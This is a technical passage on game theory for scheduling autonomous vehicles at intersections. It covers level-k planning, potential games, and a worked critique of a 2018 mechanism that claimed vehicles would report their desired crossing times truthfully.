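One way to do this is level-k reasoning, a model that economists developed to describe people who think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player ignores what others may do. A level-1 player assumes the others are at level 0 and chooses its best response. A level-2 player assumes they are at level 1 and responds to that, and so on.

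Suppose that in the game of chicken, a level-0 vehicle drives on. A level-1 vehicle expects the other to drive on, so it yields. A level-2 vehicle expects the other to yield, so it drives on. When a level-1 vehicle meets a level-2 vehicle, they play the pure equilibrium in which the level-2 vehicle goes and the level-1 vehicle yields. But two level-1 vehicles both yield, and two level-2 vehicles crash. The method therefore replaces the problem of choosing an equilibrium with the problem of assigning levels, and an owner would prefer their car to be the one at level 2.

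Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search*, turned this model of human thinking into a planning method. In their version, level 0 is a cautious starting path for each vehicle, which the computer plans by assuming that the others keep their speed. The actual vehicles reason at level 1 or 2, depending on how close they are to a conflict and how complicated the traffic is. Each solves

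$$a_i^{(k)} = \arg\max_{a_i} R_i\!\left(a_i \mid S,\, a_{-i}^{(<k)}\right).$$

Here $a_i$ is a sequence of moves for vehicle $i$, $S$ is the position, speed and heading of every vehicle, and $a_{-i}^{(<k)}$ is the set of moves that vehicle $i$ predicts for vehicles at lower levels. The reward $R_i$ combines safety, speed, comfort and how well the vehicle keeps to its path. A vehicle may only choose moves that keep it on the road, within the speed limit and clear of other vehicles.

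This greatly reduces the computation. Eight vehicles with 15 possible moves each have about 2.6 billion combinations of moves at every time step, but a vehicle that has predicted the others' moves only has to search its own. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of moves and explores the promising ones more. The vehicle then makes the first move of the best sequence and plans again.

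Lin and colleagues tested two symmetric intersections. In one, four vehicles started 18 metres from the centre and all turned left. The other had eight vehicles, half turning left and half going straight.

| Planner | Collision rate, four vehicles | Travel time, four vehicles | Collision rate, eight vehicles | Arrival rate, eight vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg game | 18.2% | 9.7 s | 47.8% | 34.7% |
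| Nash equilibrium | 14.1% | 9.1 s | 35.2% | 53.1% |
| Tree search alone | 10.7% | 8.5 s | 21.6% | 65.1% |
| Level-k with tree search | 0% | 5.3 s | 0% | 95.3% |

The level-k planner took about 21 milliseconds to plan with four vehicles and 61 with eight, which is fast enough for driving. The Nash planner's poor results are consistent with the difficulty of choosing among equilibria, which Lin and colleagues say is worse when the vehicles' positions are symmetric and none has an obvious claim to go first.

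The zero crash counts are not conclusive, because the statistical analysis of the four-vehicle case used only ten trials. A planner that crashed in one trial out of ten on average would still have about a 35% chance of completing ten without a crash. The Stackelberg planner came from work on a roundabout, so it may not have performed as well as it could in these tests.

Lin and colleagues assume that every vehicle can observe the whole scene. Their reward formula uses the same weights and reference speed for every vehicle, so each vehicle's goals are easy for the others to predict. No simulated vehicle is in more of a hurry than the rest or has a preferred crossing time to keep private.

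### Potential games

Vehicles with different goals are harder to plan for, because the computer may have to repeatedly work out each one's best response to the others. In a potential game, it can instead minimise a single function, called the potential. Whenever one player changes its move, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost.

The game of chicken above has such a potential, equal to 2 if both vehicles yield, 0 if exactly one goes and 997 if both go. If A switches from yielding to going while B yields, A's loss falls from two seconds to zero, and the potential also falls by two. If A makes the same switch while B goes, A's loss rises from three seconds to 1,000, and the potential also rises by 997. The potential is at its minimum of zero at both pure equilibria, so minimising it doesn't decide who goes first.

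Traffic often doesn't fit this pattern exactly. A small car may mind being close to a lorry more than the lorry minds being close to the car. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore allow an error $\alpha$. If $J_i$ is vehicle $i$'s cost and $\Phi$ the potential, then whenever vehicle $i$ alone changes its way of driving,

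$$|\Delta J_i - \Delta \Phi| \le \alpha.$$

When the vehicles drive in the way that minimises $\Phi$, none of them can reduce its own cost by more than $\alpha$ by driving differently. The size of $\alpha$ depends on how unequal the vehicles' effects on one another are:

$$\alpha \le T\, K_{\max} \max_i \sum_{j \ne i} |\lambda_{ij} - \lambda_{ji}|,$$

where $T$ is the length of the encounter, $K_{\max}$ the largest possible value of the closeness penalty and $\lambda_{ij}$ the weight that vehicle $i$ gives to being close to vehicle $j$. Suppose the car's weight is three, the lorry's is one, the encounter lasts ten seconds and the largest penalty is one. The bound on $\alpha$ is then 20.

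Rescaling a vehicle's costs can lower the bound. Multiplying all the lorry's costs by three does not change which way of driving is best for the lorry, but it makes both weights three, and the bound falls to zero. With three or more vehicles, there may be no rescaling that brings the bound to zero, and Hu and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the rescaling with the smallest bound.

Rescaling was tested on nine vehicles of different sizes travelling along a single road. Without rescaling, one vehicle could have cut its cost by 65% by changing only its own driving. With rescaling, no vehicle could have saved more than 4%, although the possible saving rose slightly for the three smallest vehicles.

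An equilibrium may still have a high total cost for the group. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the weights are symmetric, the total cost at the equilibrium their method selects is at most twice the lowest total that full cooperation could achieve. The guarantee weakens as the weights become more unequal, and for the car and the lorry the limit is four times the lowest total.

Hu and colleagues tested their method at an intersection with eight vehicles, two on each approach, with the same starting and target speeds. In one version, they gave the vertical road priority by assigning its vehicles a weight of 300 for departing from their target speed, compared with ten for vehicles on the minor road. The major-road vehicles crossed at close to their target speed. The leading vehicles on the minor road sped up to clear the intersection, and those behind them slowed down and waited. Without the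 priority, the leading vehicles on both roads went first and the following ones yielded when necessary. Hu and colleagues show both versions as snapshots and do not report delays or collision rates, so the test illustrates how the method behaves but does not show how well it performs compared with other methods.

Each vehicle needs only its own position and speed to drive, but the method trains the driving software for all the vehicles together beforehand, taking every vehicle's cost function and weights as given.

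### Goals that only the vehicle knows

Given the right goals, these methods can coordinate vehicles without traffic lights. The level-k planner avoided collisions in its simulations, and the potential-game method limits what any vehicle could gain by driving differently. But that limit applies to driving after the goals are fixed. If owners supplied the weights in the intersection test, the owner of a vehicle on the minor road could report a weight of 300 instead of 10, and the vehicle would be treated like one with priority.

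The same problem arises when vehicles cooperate. *Decision Making for Connected Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections* (Hang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lets vehicles form coalitions and describes each one's driving style by an aggressiveness value between −1 and 1. A higher value gives more weight to crossing quickly and less to safety, and it raises the danger the model assigns to the area in front of the vehicle. At the same speed and on the same path, this danger is about 7.4 times as high for the most aggressive vehicle as for the most cautious. If others keep clear of a vehicle that seems dangerous, its owner has a reason to exaggerate its aggressiveness.

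In the chicken game, a manager that minimises the total loss can be misled by false claims of urgency, just like one that asks whose trip is more urgent. If B claims that it would lose four seconds instead of three by yielding, the manager tells A to yield, and A could reply by claiming five. Both would still obey the final instruction, since disobeying would cause a crash. They would cross safely, but the manager would have no reliable information about who was in a hurry.

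Desired passing times raise the same difficulty if the manager uses them to calculate losses. Finding out whether a vehicle would report its time truthfully requires modelling the report as a move in the game, as Sayin and colleagues do for two vehicles.

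## Two vehicles that report when they want to pass

In the game that Sayin and colleagues analyse, two vehicles approach an intersection, each reports when it wants to pass, and the manager lets the vehicle with the earlier reported time go first. The game does not use request times, unlike the reservation protocol. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls*, a later paper that two of the same researchers co-wrote, uses a single "timestamp" that can mean the request time, the reported arrival time or the requested passing time.

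### The model

Vehicle $i$ privately knows its desired passing time $d_i$ and its earliest feasible time $e_i$, and it sends the manager a reported passing time $r_i$. All times lie on a grid with steps of length $\Delta$, the finest difference a vehicle can report. Crossing takes $\delta t$. If vehicle 1 reports the earlier time, the manager assigns

$$t_1 = r_1, \qquad t_2 = \max\{r_2,\; t_1 + \delta t + \Delta\}.$$

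The vehicle that reports the earlier time crosses at that time. The other crosses at the time it reported or, if that is too soon, one step after the first has cleared the intersection. If both report the same time, the manager tosses a fair coin to decide which goes first.

Each vehicle wants to keep its cost $c(|t_i - d_i|)$ low. The function $c$ is strictly increasing and strictly convex, so each extra second of deviation adds more cost than the one before, as with $c(x) = x^2$. The cost is the same for being three seconds early as for being three seconds late. Both vehicles have the same cost function, so the model cannot represent one being in more of a hurry than the other.

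The vehicles only have a conflict if their desired times are at most $\delta t$ apart.

### The duty to cross at the assigned time

Sayin and colleagues add to this rule a regulation that a vehicle must use the intersection exactly at its assigned time. Without it, a vehicle that wanted to cross in 24 seconds could report that it wanted to cross now, get the first slot and turn up 24 seconds later. The other vehicle would have to wait, because it cannot safely enter until the first has passed. Both vehicles would therefore report "now", regardless of when they wanted to cross.

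The regulation discourages such a claim, because a vehicle that reports a very early time and is assigned it has to be at the intersection then. But the regulation does not make truthful reporting the best strategy, for two reasons. As in the claim-based system, a vehicle can report an earlier time than it wants and keep to it. Also, the vehicle that goes second never has to keep to its reported time, because the manager assigns it a later one, so its report can be false by any amount as long as the other vehicle's is earlier.

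The same gap appears in air traffic. In *Secure Coordination for Vertiport Sequencing in Advanced Air Mobility*, Im, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) study the landing order at vertiports, landing sites for air taxis and similar aircraft. They assume that every aircraft keeps to its assigned arrival time, but an aircraft can still gain by reporting a false arrival time.

### An example with desired times of 20 and 24

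Suppose vehicle A's preferred crossing time is second 20 and vehicle B's is second 24. Crossing takes 12 seconds and the time step is one second, so the two must enter at least 13 seconds apart. (Twelve seconds is slow for a car, but it keeps the numbers whole.) Both could arrive much earlier than their preferred times, and each vehicle's disutility is the square of its deviation from its preferred time.

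If both report truthfully, A crosses at 20 and B at 33, nine seconds late. The table shows what happens if they take turns improving their reports.

| A reports | B reports | A crosses | B crosses | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 20 | 33 | 0 | 81 |
| 20 | 19 | 32 | 19 | 144 | 25 |
| 18 | 19 | 18 | 31 | 4 | 49 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 or 31 | 31 or 18 | 62.5 on average | 42.5 on average |
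| 17 | 18 | 17 | 30 | 9 | 36 |

B starts by reporting 19, because crossing five seconds early is better than crossing nine seconds late. That would make A 12 seconds late, so A reports 18 and crosses only two seconds early.

B now has three options. It can accept second place and cross at 31, seven seconds late, or undercut A again by reporting 17 and cross seven seconds early. Both carry a penalty of 49. Its best option is to match A's 18, because the coin toss then decides whether B crosses six seconds early or seven seconds late, for an average penalty of 42.5.

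The coin toss is bad for A, which would cross 11 seconds late if it lost. A therefore reports 17 and crosses three seconds early. This time B keeps its report of 18. It crosses second at 30, six seconds late, for a cost of 36, whereas matching 17 would cost 42.5 on average and reporting 16 would cost 64. A has no better report either, because with B at 18, reporting earlier than 17 would take A further from its preferred time of 20, and reporting later would risk or lose first place. The reports 17 and 18 are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

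The vehicles report only once, so these rounds describe how each might reason beforehand, not messages they send.

### Four equilibria

The pair 17 and 18 is not the only equilibrium. A can report any time $\theta$ from 14 to 17, with B one second later:

| A crosses | B crosses | A is early by | B is late by | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 27 | 6 | 3 | 45 |
| 15 | 28 | 5 | 4 | 41 |
| 16 | 29 | 4 | 5 | 41 |
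| 17 | 30 | 3 | 6 | 45 |

Above 17, B would rather fight for first place. If A reports 18, second place makes B seven seconds late while first place at the same moment makes it six seconds early, so B gains by matching. Below 14, A would rather risk losing first place. If A reports 13 and B 14, A is seven seconds early at a cost of 49. By moving to 14 and leaving it to the coin, A would be six seconds early or seven seconds late, at an average cost of 42.5. In symbols, the equilibria in this example satisfy

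$$d_A - \tfrac{\delta t}{2} \le \theta < d_B - \tfrac{\delta t}{2}.$$

Half the crossing time appears because a vehicle that goes first and enters that much before its desired time would be late by about the same amount if it went second.

B's report has to be exactly one second after A's. If it were two seconds after, A could report a time one second closer to 20 and still go first. But B gains nothing from reporting 18, because once A has reported 17, B crosses at 30 whether it reports 18, 30 or its true time of 24. The equilibrium holds only because B chooses, among reports that are equally good for it, the one that stops A from moving its report back towards 20.

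The time step also matters. If vehicles could report any fraction of a second, A would have no best response to B's report of 18, since 17.9 would be better than 17, 17.99 would be better than 17.9, and so on.

A prefers the equilibrium at 17 and B the one at 14. B can try to reach the one it prefers by reporting 15, since A's best response to that is 14. But if A expects the other equilibrium and reports 17, B crosses first at 15, nine seconds early, and A crosses at 28, eight seconds late. The total cost is then 145, far more than if both had reported truthfully. Sayin and colleagues acknowledge that, when there are several equilibria, the vehicles' choices may not form an equilibrium.

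The equilibrium reports depend on both vehicles' desired times, so each vehicle also has to know or guess the other's times, even though the desired times are supposed to be private. If B wanted to cross at 22 instead of 24, the latest equilibrium report for A would be 15, not 17.

### Why false reports can lower the total cost

When the vehicles pass at 17 and 30, their costs are 9 and 36, for a total of 45. Under truthful reporting the total is 81, all of it B's, so the false reports nearly halve the total cost.

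The two desired times are four seconds apart and the entries must be 13 seconds apart, so with A in front the vehicles must deviate by at least nine seconds in total. Truthful reporting puts all nine on B, while in the equilibrium A takes three and B six. Squaring the deviations penalises large ones disproportionately, so the total penalty is lower when the vehicles share them, at $3^2 + 6^2 = 45$ instead of $0^2 + 9^2 = 81$. If every second carried the same penalty, both totals would be nine and the lies would only move three seconds of deviation from B to A.

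When both vehicles are honest, the manager's rule prevents sharing. It never lets a vehicle cross before its reported time, so an honest A cannot cross early, even when crossing a few seconds early would greatly reduce B's cost. B's threat to go first makes A cross earlier, which compensates for this defect in the rule but raises A's cost from zero to nine.

A manager could instead split the deviation between the vehicles. The basic scheduling rule of Im and colleagues sorts aircraft by reported arrival time, then picks the schedule with the smallest sum of squared deviations from the reports. If A and B both reported honestly, it would assign them 15.5 and 28.5, each 4.5 seconds off. The squared deviations would sum to 40.5, the lowest possible total.

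B could still do better by lying. If it reported 21, the two reported times would be only one second apart, and the manager would split the 12 missing seconds equally, sending A across at 14 and B at 27. B would be three seconds late instead of 4.5, without changing the order. Fixing the defect in first-come-first-served therefore doesn't remove the reason to report an earlier time.

### The five lemmas

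Sayin and colleagues divide conflicts between two vehicles into five cases and describe the equilibria of each in a lemma. The example above falls under Lemma 3, which applies when the vehicle that wants to pass first can also arrive no later than the other, and their desired times are at most half a crossing time apart. Limits on how early the vehicles can arrive can change the equilibria. If B cannot reach the intersection before 19, it cannot challenge A at 18, so A can report anything from 14 to 18. If neither can arrive before 19, both report 19 and the coin toss decides which goes first.

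Lemma 1 covers two vehicles that want to cross at the same time. If both want to cross at 20 and can arrive early enough, both report 14, which is half a crossing time earlier than they want. The winner of the toss crosses six seconds early and the loser seven seconds late. The total cost is 85, compared with 169 if both had reported 20. If only one can arrive by 14, that one goes first.

Under Lemma 2, truthful reporting is an equilibrium when the desired times are more than half a crossing time apart. Suppose A wants to cross at 20 and B at 28. If both report truthfully, B crosses at 33, five seconds late. To go before A, B would have to cross at 19, nine seconds early, so it has no reason to lie.

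But honesty is only one of the equilibria in this case. If B reports 17, A's best response is to report 16, and B crosses at 29, one second late. According to Lemma 2, A reports a time from 16 to 19 in these dishonest equilibria, and B reports a time one second after A's. The lower limit seems to be one step too high, because A reporting 15 and B reporting 16 is also an equilibrium. A then crosses five seconds early and B crosses on time at 28, so B has shifted its whole delay onto A by reporting a time it never has to meet.

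#### When the vehicle that wants to cross later goes first

In Lemma 4, B still wants to cross later than A but, unlike in Lemma 3, it can arrive earlier. For example, the desired times could again be 20 and 24, with B able to arrive by 10.

The result depends on A's earliest feasible time. If A can arrive by 17, it reports 17 or earlier and goes first as before. If its earliest time is 18, both report 18 and a coin toss decides which goes first. If its earliest time is 19, A reports 19 because it could not honour an earlier report, and B reports 18 and goes first. B then crosses six seconds early, and A has to wait until 31, 11 seconds after it wanted to cross.

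The total cost is now $36 + 121 = 157$, nearly twice the 81 of truthful reporting. B's cost falls from 81 to 36, but A's rises from zero to 121. False reports therefore do not always lower the total cost, as they did in the first example. They lower it when the vehicles keep their order and share the deviation, but raise it when the vehicle with more room to speed up takes the other's place.

The three versions differ only by a second or two in how soon A could arrive. Its earliest arrival time may depend on its engine, its load or how far it was from the intersection when the manager requested its report, none of which is related to when its passengers want to cross.

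#### Reports that a vehicle could not honour

In Lemma 5, B cannot reach the intersection until after A's desired time. Suppose A wants to pass at 20, B wants to pass at 24, and B cannot arrive before 21, so B has no real chance of going first. Sayin and colleagues still find equilibria in which A reports a time from 14 to 17 and B reports one second later, even though B cannot arrive that early.

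Such a report works because B never has to cross at the time it reports. If B reports 15, the manager accepts this as true, and A would have to wait until 28 if it reported 20. A therefore reports 14, and the manager moves B to 27. B is now only three seconds late, whereas it would have crossed at 33 if both had reported honestly. The same bluff occurs under Lemma 1 when one of two vehicles with equal desired times cannot arrive early enough.

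The bluff is dangerous if A fails to react. If A reported 20, the manager would order B to cross at 15, which B cannot do. B would then break the regulation while A waited for an empty intersection. The bluff can still be part of an equilibrium, because B's report only has to be a best response to A's report of 14, not to a report of 20.

Lemma 5 also seems to omit some equilibria, including the one in which both vehicles report truthfully, A at 20 and B at 24. A then crosses exactly when it wants to. B would like to cross sooner than 33 but cannot arrive by 20, so it has no better report that it could honour. By the same reasoning, it is also an equilibrium for A to report 18 or 19 and B to report a time one second later. Sayin and colleagues themselves argue in their proof of Lemma 1 that a vehicle can't undercut a time it cannot reach. The omission does not affect their broader conclusion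 that every two-vehicle conflict has at least one equilibrium in which neither vehicle chooses its report at random.

A manager could block the bluff by rejecting any report that a vehicle's position and speed make impossible. In this example, B could then report 21 at the earliest, A would report 20, and the vehicles would cross at 20 and 33. This effectively restores honest reporting but brings back the total cost of 81, compared with 41 to 45 when B bluffs successfully.

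### If being early costs little or nothing

What limits the undercutting in all these cases is that an early crossing is unpleasant. The assumption that it is exactly as unpleasant as a late one is unusual in transport research. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, give a standard formula for the cost of arriving at time $t$ when a traveller would like to arrive at $t^*$. With $E$ for the cost of each second of earliness and $L$ for each second of lateness, it is

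$$f(t) = E\,[t^* - t]^+ + L\,[t - t^*]^+,$$

where $[x]^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. They note that $E$ is generally smaller than $L$, because arriving early is usually less bad than arriving late by the same amount. They also give a version with squared deviations, for cases where ten minutes' lateness is more than ten times as bad as one minute's.

Their formula concerns arrival at a destination, where someone who is early for work has to fill the time. The case for a high $E$ is even weaker at an intersection halfway through a trip. Most passengers would be glad to get through sooner, though speeding up may use fuel and jolt them.

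A and B want to pass at times 20 and 24, and both can arrive much earlier. If a second early and a second late have the same cost, the latest equilibrium report for A is 17, as it was with squared costs. If a second late has twice the cost of a second early, the latest equilibrium report falls to 15. If A reported 16, B would be five seconds late in second place. That has the same cost as being ten seconds early, so B would still rather compete for first place.

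If a vehicle loses only by crossing late, B will undercut A as long as going second would make B late at all. The reports then fall one second at a time. B reports 19, A 18, B 17, and so on until A reports 12, which would have B cross at 25. B would still be one second late, so it reports 11. A would then cross at 24, four seconds late, so it reports 10. B can now cross at 24 without any loss, so it has no reason to undercut A again and could even report its true time.

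If A had named 11, the undercutting would have stopped, because B can enter at 24 if A enters 13 seconds earlier. In general, the vehicles undercut each other until the one in second place is no longer late. When both vehicles have the same desired time, the first has to cross early by a full crossing time plus one step, instead of by half a crossing time as in Lemma 1.

If the vehicles can arrive that early, A crosses nine or ten seconds before its desired time at no cost to itself and B crosses on time, so the total cost is zero, compared with 81 under truthful reporting. The regulation does not deter A from reporting a false time, because A incurs no cost by crossing at the time it reported.

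In practice, vehicles can only report times at which they can physically arrive. If neither A nor B can arrive before 15, both report 15 and the loser of the toss crosses at 28, eight seconds late if it is A and four if it is B. If B can arrive by 13 and A only by 15, B goes first, although it wants to cross later than A. The manager asked for desired times, but the order depends only on how early each vehicle can arrive.

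### More than two vehicles

*A strategic model of job arrivals to a single machine* (Glazer, Hassin and Ravner, 2017) analyses almost the same game for any number of participants. Customers choose when to send a job to a machine that serves them in order of arrival, and each wants their job to start at a particular time. In the basic version, all customers want the same start time, every job takes equally long, and ties are settled at random. The arrival time in this model corresponds to the reported passing time.

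They prove that in equilibrium all customers arrive at the same moment. Measured in service times, with the desired start at zero, one such moment for $n$ customers is

$$t = -(n-1)\,\frac{L}{L+E}.$$

For two customers, it is the only equilibrium. When $L = E$, it gives half a service time before the desired start, as in Lemma 1. As $E$ falls towards zero, it approaches one service time before it, as in the lateness-only case above.

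The formula gives earlier times as the number of customers grows. Ten vehicles that all want to cross at the same moment, with 13 seconds between entries, would all report a time 58.5 seconds too early if being early were as bad as being late, and close to 117 seconds too early if being early hardly mattered. Very few vehicles could arrive two minutes ahead of time. Glazer and colleagues also consider a machine that opens only at a set time. If that time is later than every equilibrium arrival time in the unrestricted game, all the customers arrive the instant it opens, just as A and B both report 15 when neither can get there sooner.

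For three or more customers there is a range of equilibria around this time, and the range may not contain the best outcome. In one of their examples, five customers face a penalty for lateness five times that for earliness. The total penalty is lowest when the first job starts four service times early, so that nobody is late, but in equilibrium the customers arrive between about 2.7 and 3.6 service times early. They arrive too late because a customer who moved forward to be first would bear the whole penalty of being earliest while the others got most of the benefit.

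Customers can also arrive at the same time in equilibrium when their desired start times differ slightly, or when there is a small penalty for waiting in the queue, if there are at least three of them. With only two identical customers, for whom the penalties for earliness and lateness are equal, any waiting penalty eliminates this equilibrium, because each would rather arrive a moment before the other than risk standing in line. Autonomous vehicles may avoid this problem, because a vehicle that learns its crossing time well in advance can slow down on the approach and need not wait at the line.

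## A mechanism meant to make the two vehicles report truthfully

When the reporting game has several equilibria, the two vehicles may aim for different ones. Sayin and colleagues therefore propose a mechanism that chooses one for them. Each vehicle tells the mechanism its desired passing time and its earliest feasible time. The mechanism finds the pairs of reports that would be equilibria, picks the pair with the lowest total cost, and sends it to the intersection manager. The manager still lets the vehicle with the earlier reported passing time go first. Sayin and colleagues call the mechanism strategy-proof, meaning neither vehicle could gain by lying to it.

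### Picking the best equilibrium

Because the cost function is convex, the cheapest compromise is for both vehicles to deviate equally. If A wants to cross before B, A should then cross at

$$\theta^* = \theta_A - \frac{\delta t - (\theta_B - \theta_A)}{2},$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the desired passing times and $\delta t$ is the crossing time. The numerator is the number of seconds by which the desired times are too close together, and A takes half of it by crossing early. In the earlier example, A wants to cross at 20, B wants to cross at 24 and crossing takes 12 seconds, so the desired times are eight seconds too close and $\theta^*$ is 16. B would ideally cross at 28, but the manager leaves one more second between vehicles, so B crosses at 29.

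The formula is the same for every convex cost function that the two vehicles share, so the designer does not need to know how much passengers dislike each second of deviation.

Sometimes no equilibrium reaches this compromise, often because a vehicle cannot arrive early enough. When there are several equilibria but none reaches it, the principle of Theorem 1 is to choose the closest one. Suppose A can arrive no earlier than second 17 and B no earlier than second 19. In equilibrium A reports 17 or 18, and the theorem selects 17. If instead A cannot arrive before second 20 but B can arrive by second 10, B goes first in equilibrium, at 18 or 19, and the theorem selects 18.

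Sayin and colleagues turn these choices into a table of reports for the mechanism to send. The table has some errors. In the last case, it lists B's crossing time as 10 instead of 18, apparently because it uses a minimum where the theorem uses a maximum. The row for the main example, which does not have this problem, gives A's report as $\theta^*$ or A's earliest feasible time, whichever is later, and B's report as one second after A's. If $\theta^*$ falls halfway between two whole seconds that A can reach, the mechanism picks one of them at random.

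### Lying to the mechanism

Sayin and colleagues give no numerical example of a false report, but the results below follow from their table. The true desired times are still 20 and 24, both vehicles can arrive by second 10, and costs are again squared deviations from the true desired times.

| A says | B says | A crosses | B crosses | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 16 | 29 | 16 | 25 |
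| 22 | 24 | 17 | 30 | 9 | 36 |
| 20 | 22 | 15 | 28 | 25 | 16 |
| 22 | 22 | 16 or 29 | 29 or 16 | 48.5 on average | 44.5 on average |

If both vehicles report truthfully, A is four seconds early and B is five seconds late. If A reports 22 instead, $\theta^*$ becomes $22 - (12 - 2)/2 = 17$, and A is only three seconds early. If B reports 22 while A is truthful, $\theta^*$ becomes 15, and B is only four seconds late. Each vehicle can therefore gain by misreporting when the other is truthful, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof.

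If both vehicles report 22, the mechanism treats them as wanting the same time and sends the manager two equal reports. A coin toss then decides the order, and both vehicles do much worse. Choosing between the truth and 22 is therefore a game of chicken, in which each vehicle does best if only it lies.

If the vehicles can report any desired time, it is also an equilibrium for A to report 21 and B to report 22. A then crosses at 15 or 16 and B crosses 13 seconds later. Neither vehicle has reported its true time, but the total cost is 41, the same as under honest reporting.

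A can get the same advantage without misstating its desired time. If it says that it wants to cross at 20 but cannot arrive before 17, the mechanism has it cross at 17, and the manager would find it hard to disprove the claim about its earliest arrival.

### Where the proof goes wrong

Sayin and colleagues give a short proof that their mechanism is strategy-proof. They argue that, by the revelation principle, a truthful mechanism can reproduce the socially best equilibrium, and that neither vehicle has a reason to misreport because their mechanism already selects the best actions for both.

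But the principle applies only when each participant's strategy depends on its own private information alone. This condition is part of Nisan's definition of a strategy in the textbook that the proof cites. The equilibrium reports in the 2018 mechanism instead depend on both vehicles' times. When A says 22 instead of 20, the mechanism changes A's report to the manager from 16 to 17 and B's from 17 to 18.

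A gains from lying because the lie also changes B's report. If A had moved its own report to 17 while B's stayed at 17, a coin toss would have decided the order, and A would have crossed at 17 or 30, at an average cost of 54.5 instead of 16. The equilibrium ensures only that A can't gain by changing its own report alone, so it doesn't prevent a lie that makes the mechanism change B's report as well. B's lie works the same way, by shifting A's report from 16 to 15.

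*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) had already described this problem. It considers a mediator, a computer that collects players' reports and suggests an action to each player. The paper rejects the "tempting approach" of computing an equilibrium from the reports and suggesting it, because a player can make the mediator compute an equilibrium of the wrong game by staying out or misreporting.

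### How much a vehicle needs to know

To benefit from lying, A needs some idea of what B will report. Suppose B is honest and A knows only that B wants to cross at some whole second from 21 to 26, each equally likely. Reporting 21 lowers A's average cost from 18.9 to 18.2, but reporting 22 raises it to 25.5 because A then risks losing first place. If B's desired time could be anything from 14 to 26, A does slightly better by telling the truth than by reporting a time one second earlier or later.

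So the mechanism discourages some lies when vehicles know little about one another. This property is weaker than strategy-proofness and depends on the traffic. It may also offer little protection in practice, because if B's desired time is the time it would arrive without speeding up or braking, A's sensors could estimate it from B's distance and speed.

A designer could try to apply the revelation principle correctly by starting from strategies that depend only on a vehicle's own times and its beliefs about the other vehicle. Truthful reporting would then be each vehicle's best choice on average, given those beliefs. But the likely times at a crossing change between rush hour and midnight. This matters because, when two or more participants have private information, the principle holds in every setting only if the designer knows the probability distribution of that information (Whitmeyer,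 2026, *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*). The designer must also assume that participants will play the equilibrium the designer prefers.

### Averages, medians and fixed priorities

The formula for $\theta^*$ can be rearranged as

$$\theta^* = \frac{\theta_A + \theta_B}{2} - \frac{\delta t}{2}.$$

A crosses at the average of the two reported times, minus half the time a vehicle takes to cross. Adding one second to either report therefore makes both vehicles cross half a second later, ignoring rounding and assuming the order stays the same. A crosses earlier than it prefers, so it overstates its time to delay both crossings, while B crosses later than it prefers and understates its time to bring them forward.

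Averages in general are open to this kind of manipulation. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, study a vote in which each person names a number from 0 to 1 and the average wins. If one of two voters wants 0.3 and the other wants 0.6, honest votes give 0.45. But the second voter gains by voting 1, and the first responds by voting 0, which makes the result 0.5. In equilibrium, most voters choose 0 or 1. Vehicles in the 2018 mechanism cannot exaggerate that far, because A would lose first place by naming a later time than B.

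People may not fully exploit an averaging rule. Renault and Trannoy cite an experiment in which participants did not strongly misrepresent their preferences, and the outcome fell between the honest and the fully strategic one. This finding may carry over only partly to vehicles, because a manufacturer could calculate a profitable lie once and install it in every car it sells.

A median is harder to exploit than an average because exaggerating a report that is already above or below the median does not move it. Suppose A always crosses first and B follows 13 seconds later, so only A's crossing time needs to be settled. A prefers to cross at 20 seconds, while B prefers A to cross at 11 so that B can cross at 24. Before seeing the reports, the manager adds a time of its own, say 15, and uses the median of the three. If A reports 22 instead of 20, the median is still 15. If A reports 13, the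 median falls to 13, which is worse for A. B cannot pull the result towards 11 either.

This depends on preferences being single-peaked, meaning that a vehicle likes a time less the further it is from its favourite, whether earlier or later. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that choosing the median report is then strategy-proof for any odd number of voters, as is always choosing the lowest. Moulin (2017), in *One-dimensional mechanism design*, adds fixed votes to the real ones, as the manager does with its 15, and gives a more general rule that suits a crossing better.

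Moulin's rule starts from a benchmark set in advance, such as A at 15 and B at 28. It moves each vehicle towards the time it reports and keeps the gains as equal as the constraints allow. If the desired times are 12 for A and 24 for B, A crosses at 12 and B at 25, each three seconds closer to its desired time than under the benchmark. If they are 20 and 40, both vehicles cross at their desired times. As long as both vehicles can arrive at the assigned times, neither can gain by misreporting its desired time, and neither ends up worse off than under the benchmark. If the desired times are 20 and 24, the vehicles stay at the benchmark, and the total cost is 41. This equals the total cost under the 2018 mechanism, but only because 15 and 28 happened to be a good benchmark for these two vehicles.

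The theorem behind this rule requires a convex set of possible schedules, which means that a schedule halfway between two safe ones must also be safe. This holds if A always goes first, but not if either vehicle may go first. For example, it is safe for A to enter at 10 and B at 23, or the reverse, but in the schedule halfway between these, both vehicles enter at 16.5 and crash. The manager would therefore have to decide the order using something other than the desired times, such as a sensor's record of which vehicle reached the approach first.

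Fixed priorities do not need a convex set. If A has priority, it crosses at 20, and B takes the best time left, which is 33. B's report cannot affect A, and each vehicle gets the best time available to it, so neither has a reason to lie. But B bears the whole deviation, so the total cost is 81, the same as under first-come-first-served with honest reports and about twice that of the compromise.

### What remains of the 2018 paper

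Sayin and colleagues published the paper at the 2018 American Control Conference and still described the mechanism as strategy-proof in the published abstract. No correction or reply seems to have appeared under the paper's title, though later work that cites it may discuss the problem.

The error does not affect the analysis of the original reporting game, because the lemmas about its equilibria do not use the revelation principle. It also does not affect the finding that honest reports under first-come-first-served do not necessarily give the lowest total cost.

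The mechanism would also schedule the vehicles if something else made the reports honest, such as one company owning both vehicles. But a manager with reliable times could calculate the compromise directly, without playing a reporting game on the vehicles' behalf. To get reliable times from rival owners, a designer could charge for the delay each vehicle causes, an approach Sayin and colleagues explored in a separate paper.

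### From two vehicles to many

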